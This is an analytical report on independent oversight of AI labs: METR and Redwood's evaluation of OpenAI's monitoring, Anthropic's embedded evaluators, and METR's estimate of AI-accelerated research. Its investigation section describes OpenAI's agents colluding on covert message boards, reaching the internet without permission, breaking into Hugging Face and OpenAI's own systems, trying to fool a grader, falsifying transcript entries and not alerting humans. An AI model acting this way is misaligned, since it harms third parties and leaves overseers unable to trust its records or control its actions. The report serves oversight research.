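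The redaction terms are harder to defend because METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they could in some earlier evaluations. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the summary OpenAI cut, if any. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. That may be its usual practice, but METR and Redwood could not do so here. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

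The summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the researchers finished. They assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, about a week after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring while they worked, and said their findings helped it strengthen its safeguards as it did so. The findings are therefore better evidence of OpenAI's safeguards around the time of the attack than of those it had by the autumn.

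### From pilots to a team on site

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. The first step of his plan was to embed evaluators in the companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that month to give independent evaluators access similar to employees'. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also welcomed the idea, but cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight.

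Six days after the essay, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that it will work with other evaluators and that Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers.

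On 15 October, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR and the three tiers it now sorts evaluators into. The table is based on Reuters' account.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly scoped investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
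| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. In October it described all its partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. That includes its partnership with Accenture, even though Anthropic had written in September that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's.

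Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. METR can learn most of what it needs about dangerous agents without customer data or privileged material, but it relied partly on architecture to rule out long chains of unwritten reasoning in the four companies' models. Anthropic decides when to share architectural details. Clubic reports that the company fears leaks, because these evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share the details after internal approval when the stakes justify it.

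METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms are much better than those METR and Redwood had at OpenAI in the summer. METR has said that its report "will openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work."

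Since the announcement, METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. The first review did not use the new access. METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic was more in-depth, but Anthropic redacted it heavily, which showed how much a company can withhold even without a veto.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so a damaging report on Anthropic's models could hurt its sales as well as its relationship with a client. More than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter on the day of the announcement asking that embedded evaluators have no other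 significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture appears not to meet.

Accenture might still meet Anthropic's own standard for independence. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a very large consultancy, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business. But an evaluator can want to keep a client happy without depending on it, and the managers responsible for the Anthropic account might care a great deal about losing it.

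Anthropic argues that the work is too important and urgent to wait for a better funding system. It says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. That would end the direct payment, but Accenture would still have its other business with Anthropic. Anthropic also argues that embedded evaluators make its accountability "more verifiable" without reducing it, and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

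METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. When Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, it was discussing an arrangement in which METR would pay for its own embedded work. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which does not address the personal ties.

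Differences in funding could matter as much as differences in independence. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation, or about $200 million a year. METR has to spread its $71 million in recent commitments across all its work. Unless someone sets up the pooled fund that Anthropic favours, the evaluator with the closest commercial ties to the company may be able to hire the most people.

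### Six people and a bank examiner

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to catch dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, while bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, so the bank cannot simply remove them.

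Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, objects to the comparison because the team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag, adding that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. He argues that evaluators with the same access as employees would also face the same volume of risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results. Six people who also have to design their own evaluations would spend most of their time keeping up, and would leave some of the material unreviewed. Krell still prefers the arrangement to none, but thinks people should treat its findings as those of a pilot.

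Six people cannot read everything, but a small team can still find important problems. The OpenAI exercise took two people three weeks. Six people working for a year would do roughly 50 times as much work. They could examine far more than either exercise did and would have time to check whether the company's fixes worked.

The evaluators could not vouch for the parts they did not examine. The team's size hardly matters when it reports a serious flaw, because one well-documented flaw is enough to show a problem. But readers need to know which systems the team examined, and for how long, to judge a report that it found nothing seriously wrong. METR's promise to describe the scope of its work is therefore as important as its freedom to publish.

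METR cannot easily lend the team more staff either. The six evaluators work under binding confidentiality agreements and apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what they see. Anthropic has a good reason to restrict access, since each person who learns its secrets could leak them. But this also gives it an incentive to keep the team small while its models and its use of them grow. Krell's suggested test is whether Anthropic lets the number of embedded evaluators rise as its models become more capable.

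Other security specialists were more enthusiastic. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for and hoped it would become standard across the industry. His view is largely compatible with Krell's, because Strand praised the access and Krell doubted that six people could make full use of it.

### The risk of growing close

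Evaluators who share an office with the people they examine may come to like them, adopt their assumptions and give them the benefit of the doubt. Gyges had already argued that METR was too close to Anthropic socially when METR was still reviewing the company's reports from outside. Working side by side could make this worse. But good relationships also help embedded evaluators learn things, because an engineer is more likely to mention a worrying result to someone she trusts.

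Some measures that companies want for protecting secrets could make the problem harder to manage. According to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express in October, the measures under discussion included having employees observe embedded teams as they work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observers would discourage the private conversations in which staff might raise concerns, and METR has asked developers to allow private interviews. Limiting evaluators to one company at a time would give them less to compare that company against. An evaluator who has seen only Anthropic's monitoring might accept as normal a weakness that a rival has already fixed.

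Rotating the evaluators, as bank supervisors do, would limit how close they get to the staff. But more people would know the company's secrets, and each newcomer would need time to learn how its systems work. The published terms for the METR team don't mention rotation.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether working inside Anthropic had affected METR's judgement. METR sharply criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, before METR's team started working there. If its later reports are milder, Anthropic may have improved, or METR may have become more forgiving. A second team from another organisation could help settle the question, and Anthropic expects frontier companies to work with several evaluators at once. But Anthropic's other evaluators currently have less access than METR, so they could not check most of the conclusions METR reaches from inside the company.

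## Investigations after an incident

After a real incident, investigators can read what the agents did and how they reasoned about it, whereas an evaluator testing a company's monitoring has to guess what a misbehaving agent might try. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research published a detailed investigation of this kind into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

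OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could hack. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks with its cyber classifiers switched off. It intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

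Many of the tasks are probably impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that nobody could exploit 30–40% of the programs in the intended way. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July, some of them began leaving messages for each other on an internal service meant for downloading software. Agents also reached the internet.

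On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. A day later agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster of machines. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the outside investigators never learned why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

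Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. It linked the breach to the agents on 20 July, while investigating a separate alert. Its security staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI told the public a day later.

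### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist carried out the outside inquiry. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, answer seven questions that they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI also use them internally?
- What instructions did the agents have?
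- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did separate agents collaborate, and how?
- Did the design of the benchmark contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The team used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, a broader right than some of METR's other agreements allow.

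The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the team back twice, and the data improved greatly over the three visits.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Little with confidence, partly because the full record of messages arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | How agents reasoned about ethics and organised their messages, but from a minority of the relevant activity |
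| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | How the agents' joint projects developed, and that agents had falsified some records |

OpenAI had chosen most of the early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, so they showed the break-in better than the days of activity that led to it. On 3 August the investigators asked for broader data. OpenAI said assembling it would take substantial time and chose to go ahead with the existing set. The investigators therefore warned in their next draft that they could be missing important events. OpenAI repeated their analysis, found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity, and invited the investigators back to see a fuller set.

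To check that set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. Because many transcripts had gaps, the records covered a little over 90% of that activity.

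On the last visit, the team learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was part of the name of an agent, one of the main organisers. The team had previously thought it was a stage of some project. They also discovered the falsified records only on this visit. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, the public report would have lacked one of its most important findings.

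### What the agents were doing

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

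Wijk and colleagues found that the agents hardly needed to steal the answers, the obvious motive for the attack. Within hours of discovering each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the program. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way, so they spent days trying to get past that check. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

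The investigators think most agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. They used AI to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
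| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI had to choose one main motive per agent, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. The order of events is better evidence, because agents that already had a way to produce every answer had little reason to break into another company to get them.

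Agents also took on work that could not help them individually. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents it chose often passed parts of the work to others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the group. Others pressed agents with little remaining computing budget to take part.

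Agents generally recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. One agent refused to join the attack. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, although the same agent had found the Hugging Face credentials. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of these agents did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

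At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that did not match what the agent had done. All the cases the team found were small tests and easy to spot. In their reasoning, agents described fooling the automated scorer and almost never mentioned human investigators. But the scorer they imagined would have read the same kind of transcript that human investigators rely on, so a technique that fooled the scorer could also mislead investigators. At least 20% of the agents expressed interest in tampering with their records. The team found no case in which an agent successfully changed an earlier entry.

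### Two reports on the same attack

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The report drew on the outside team's work, but the team did not see it before publication and had not agreed to check it.

| Subject | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Almost entirely 7–13 July | April to late July |
| Purpose of the attack | Mainly to learn about the scorer | To find solutions to the tasks |
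| Falsified records | Found in about 7% of transcripts | No observed attempt affected the logs its graders or monitors see |
| Warnings before the attack | Mentioned briefly, but the response was out of scope | Several signals that could have led to earlier action |
| Compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | Out of scope | Described |
| Origins in training | Out of scope | Training had rewarded cheating and improvised communication |
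| The agents' own words | Many messages, and up to 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning | Almost none |

The disagreement about motive affects how a company should prevent the next attack. If the agents were looking for answers, keeping the answers offline would remove much of their reason to attack. If they were trying to understand the grading, they might attack any system with information about it, including the company's own. METR and Redwood repeated their view to Fortune, saying that nearly all of the agents' effort had gone into making their flags look legitimate (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

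The statements about falsified records are harder to reconcile. OpenAI may mean that its graders and monitors read different logs from the transcripts it gave the investigators. If they read the same transcripts, its statement conflicts with the 96 cases. Neither report shows which they read, and a monitor that reads false records could miss an attack. METR argued in October that AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security.

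OpenAI gives a much fuller history. Agents left their first note for one another during training in May. On 26 May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again using a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July, heavy use by agents knocked the software service offline, and OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and let cyber tests resume on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board a day later.

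OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response" and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. How the company handled those signals is probably the best evidence in this incident of how safely it operates, but outsiders had no mandate to examine it. They could not ask why staff let the June run continue, or whether anyone had objected.

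OpenAI also reports that on 19 July, after the period the outside team could study, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in its own cloud systems and obtained credentials for other internal services. In a separate run that day, agents using a different unreleased model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, regained administrator access to the software service with material that earlier agents had left behind. For anyone worried about rogue deployments, agents taking control of the systems that run them is arguably more alarming than the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI is the only source here for the 19 July events.

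OpenAI's explanation of the causes comes from its own review of past training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the incident. The company had also taught its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they generalised from this to unofficial channels. During one of the training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases rose sharply.

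Several of OpenAI's reassuring claims are about what would have happened under other conditions. It found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for its products. It also says its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI devised these tests after the attack, when it knew what to look for, and no outsider has confirmed the results. An alert alone would not have been enough, since staff received one in June and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, which addresses that problem more directly.

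Forlini points out that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents. Hugging Face's account of the attack included lines of code, but OpenAI's did not. Wijk and colleagues only outlined the instructions, under which agents had to use the specified vulnerability and would fail if they used any other approach. Their private report to OpenAI had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version to protect its intellectual property, and the team paraphrased others. Readers know least about the research model, which did most of the damage, because OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used that model.

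### Reading transcripts with AI

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading at a normal speed would need about 50 hours to read one million, so three people could have read only a tiny fraction in six days. The team gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. The agents searched the transcripts for particular behaviours, sorted messages by topic and picked out passages for the humans to read. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the team could properly check.

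Wijk and colleagues report that the AI made errors they did not notice for some time and often failed to highlight the most important findings. They think a reasonable human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes. An early search for deception missed the falsified records completely. A later search designed to find them still missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

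The AI was also too sympathetic to the agents it was reading about, and often accepted their point of view. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a bland, misleading description. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying this was, partly because the agent had approval from the message board. But the message board consisted of other agents taking part in the same attack.

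A more basic problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models under investigation. The team saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but could not rule this out. They also noted that reading about agents colluding might have encouraged it to collude. Giving a sample of the transcripts to another developer's model would have been a useful check. OpenAI might have refused to send confidential records to a rival, but it could have run an open-weight model on its own machines.

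These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The team could count messages with simple searches and use random samples to test whether the transcripts were complete. The 7% figure is probably too low, because the known errors were all missed cases. A sympathetic reader could most easily have skewed the reassuring finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, and the investigators say their searches could have missed stronger examples.

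Resets had also wiped parts of many transcripts, and extensive falsification could have gone undetected. The investigators doubt that any agent managed this, because they would have expected to see some attempts that went beyond small tests but fell short of complete success. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained access that could have let them delete messages. The investigators think significant deletion was unlikely, because they saw agents try and fail to delete messages and saw little reason for them to do so. However, they had no transcripts from 19 July to check this against.

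### Whether partial access was worth it

Critics have objected that the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow for such a serious incident. They point out that the investigation excluded the compromise of OpenAI's systems and relied on a model that had taken part in the attack, and that OpenAI could redact the report. Some argue that such an inquiry should not count as independent, and that this one gave OpenAI good publicity without much scrutiny.

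The investigators could not run the research model, which was an especially serious limit. With access, they could have given it only solvable tasks, or told it plainly that nobody would read its transcript, and watched whether it still cheated. Without such experiments, they could describe what accompanied the misbehaviour but could not show what caused it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution after an attack. A few supervised tests on an isolated machine would still have been possible in principle, although OpenAI had just learned how hard this model is to isolate.

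Wijk and colleagues defend the decision to investigate early and on limited terms. OpenAI was still conducting its own investigation, and its staff's understanding was changing along with that of the outside investigators. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine researchers, whom they describe as forthcoming. They also worried that a difficult experience would discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they acknowledge that this influenced their judgement when drafting, editing and redacting. They still stand by their conclusions and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

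The results support much of this defence. The outside team revealed that agents had falsified records in the transcripts and had probably attacked Hugging Face to study the grading. OpenAI played down the first finding in its own report and omitted the second. The team also started with poor data and stated publicly what was missing, which got it far better data than refusing to begin would have.

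The defence is weaker on scope. In early August, OpenAI was still working out what had happened, which is a good reason to leave its response out of the first inquiry but not out of a later one. As of 23 November, METR's list of publications includes no second inquiry into the attack. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring that summer, but the public learned little from this about why staff had missed the earlier signals. Companies could therefore also treat the inquiry as a precedent for inviting outsiders to study only how their agents behaved, and not how the company did.

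### METR's proposal for such inquiries

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR had published its view of what a proper investigation should involve. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to establish the causes, scope and character of the misbehaviour, including which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. It wanted them to run the models, read full transcripts and interview staff, but allowed for narrower inquiries at first.

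The table compares the proposal with what happened at OpenAI.

| What METR proposed | What the OpenAI inquiry achieved |
|---|---|
| Identify the models and conditions | Mostly done, with some details about the main model redacted |
| Establish which safeguards were active | Partly done, because the team noted that the classifiers were off but could not assess how well other safeguards worked |
| Describe the agents' actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration | Done for 7–13 July |
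| Find out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern | Out of scope |
| Find out whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances | Out of scope |
| Explain how the behaviour arose in training and how to fix it | Out of scope |
| Run the models involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Read full transcripts | Nearly done, on the third visit |
| Interview staff | Done, with nine researchers |

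The inquiry gave a good account of what happened but explained the causes poorly. The three topics it left out would help most in predicting the next incident. OpenAI addressed two of them itself by describing earlier message boards and tracing the behaviour to training. The third was whether the agents would have gone further, and OpenAI tested this only under conditions that should make them behave better.

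METR could not have answered all of this in six days. Explaining how a behaviour arose might require rerunning parts of the training, and finding a wider pattern would mean searching records from unrelated projects. But a company could give outsiders its own analysis of these questions and let them check a sample of the evidence, much as METR does when it reviews a risk report. This would have been especially useful for OpenAI's claim that cheating increased during training, because the company had already done the analysis.

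### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic has also had incidents, but METR had published no investigation of them by 23 November, so the public still depends mainly on the company's account. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had unauthorised access to the open internet. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July and the fourth in September.

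Anthropic's explanation differs from OpenAI's. Anthropic says it told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but connected it to the real internet by mistake. If Claude believed it was in a simulation, its attacks are weaker evidence that it is willing to cause harm. An outside investigator would want to check whether Claude kept believing this, since a model might notice signs that its targets were real and carry on anyway. The chains of thought from those runs could help answer that.

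In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into third parties' systems in January, and Anthropic discovered this only in August. It found the four cases by scanning about 481 million transcripts, far too many for people to read, so the count depends on how good the search was. METR and Redwood's experience at OpenAI suggests that an automated search can miss a lot. An outsider could test the search by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. METR's team inside Anthropic has the access to attempt this.

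## Internal records on how fast AI research is moving

Anthropic has also been slow to notice changes in the speed of its own research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus the company filed before its stock-market listing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had happened before.

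The speed of AI research matters because it determines how long people have to find out whether each new model is safe. If a company's models help build their successors, each better model speeds up work on the next, which leaves less and less time for testing. This loop is known as recursive self-improvement. METR worries that extreme and risky capabilities could then emerge suddenly.

Outsiders can plot the benchmark scores of released models, but a company's best models may still be unreleased. By the end of October, Anthropic had trained but not released three models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Including internal models makes it harder to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, which thezvi writes one could argue from released models alone.

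Measured progress also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI combines many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, while outside estimates put it on the existing trend on Epoch's. He could not get a clear explanation of the difference, but his best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks.

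Even a complete set of scores would not show why progress had sped up. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four public measures at around the time models began to reason at length before answering. A change in training methods could cause that acceleration even if AI did none of the research. To tell the causes apart, an outsider needs records of staff, computing power and how researchers use AI.

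### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR worked with Anthropic's internal records on the pace of AI research. On 5 November it published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating the company's research and a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. The project began before METR's embedded team existed and was separate from it. METR asked whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck would prevent further acceleration.

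METR got most of the data it requested from Anthropic, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and computing power, headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and forecasts for a future model. It also interviewed about 15 employees and met frequently with two researchers who it believed knew the most at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration of AI research.

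The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic supplied.

### Two years of progress in one

METR's best estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

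Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from an index called the AECI. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's simplest version of the comparison, that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. If its models had gained 20 points over those two years and another 20 in the year that followed, their rate of improvement would have doubled from 10 points a year to 20, which doesn't mean that the models became twice as capable.

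METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models. Most versions gave an estimate near 2, but they ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, which would be less alarming than pulling ahead of them. Another is that it had tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks.

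In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez calls an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord the strongest she has seen. Ord points out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he estimates a speed-up of about 1.4 times, which is still substantial. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. Readers cannot check the redacted evidence.

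METR lists several other ways it could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal year look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and benchmarks sometimes understate what models can do. For instance, models' scores in mathematics have barely accelerated, even as the models have begun to solve famous open problems.

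### What doubled, and how much of it AI caused

The pace of progress is easily confused with the share of the acceleration that is due to AI and with the share of research work that AI does. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. This does not imply that AI does 80% of the research or is responsible for 80% of the progress, though many people would read it that way.

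If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20, the acceleration is 10 points. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, it accounts for 8 of the year's 20 points, or 40% of the progress.

The share of research tasks that AI leads does not determine how fast research moves. If AI led 26 of every 100 equally long tasks and people did the other 74 at their old speed, staff could complete about 1.35 times as many tasks as before. To double their output, they would also need AI's help with the tasks they still lead. AI could also lead most tasks and barely affect the pace if researchers spent their time waiting for computers to run experiments.

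METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez says a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but would not explain why it has lasted. METR thinks such causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI has since become the main cause. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, which fits that view. But many other things changed at Anthropic that year, and most of METR's reasoning on this point is redacted, so readers have less reason to trust the 80% than the doubling.

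In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Mythos 5. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reasons: staff put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

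Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must nevertheless have become far more than twice as productive. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She notes that models improve through both computing power and better algorithms. If each used to contribute 5 of the 10 points, and computing power still contributes 5, then algorithms must now contribute 15, three times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this increase.

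Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the rate would take four times as much labour, and tripling it nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research moves faster, so she guesses that sustaining the pace now takes about a tenfold gain. This is close to what staff reported, but Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and agreement between a rough model and a weak poll does not make either reliable.

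### How Anthropic's figures compare

Anthropic has published several measures of its own. In September 2026 it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a change in how they rate it could affect the result.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code as before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." According to The Decoder, 130 employees surveyed in March put the productivity gain from Mythos Preview at fourfold, and Anthropic thought the real figure was a bit lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic valued its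 AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely.

These figures describe work and productivity. The next table has figures on the pace of capability progress, which can be compared with METR's estimate.

| Source | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Less than 2 times |
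| The private version of that report, by METR's calculation | 1.97 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, from the AECI | 1.9 times |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times |

METR's 1.9 is higher than the figure in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

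Claude leading 26% of the work is consistent with a doubling of the pace. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, which would not count as work that Claude leads. METR (2026) had warned in its May review that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

METR's estimate is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in the Opus 5.5 system card that it had seen no sustained doubling due to AI. Part of the gap is due to timing, since the card came out in September and METR's estimate is for October. The statement also covers only the speedup due to AI. In the example above, AI alone raised the rate from 10 points to 18, or 1.8 times, so someone could accept both of METR's estimates and still say that AI had not doubled the pace.

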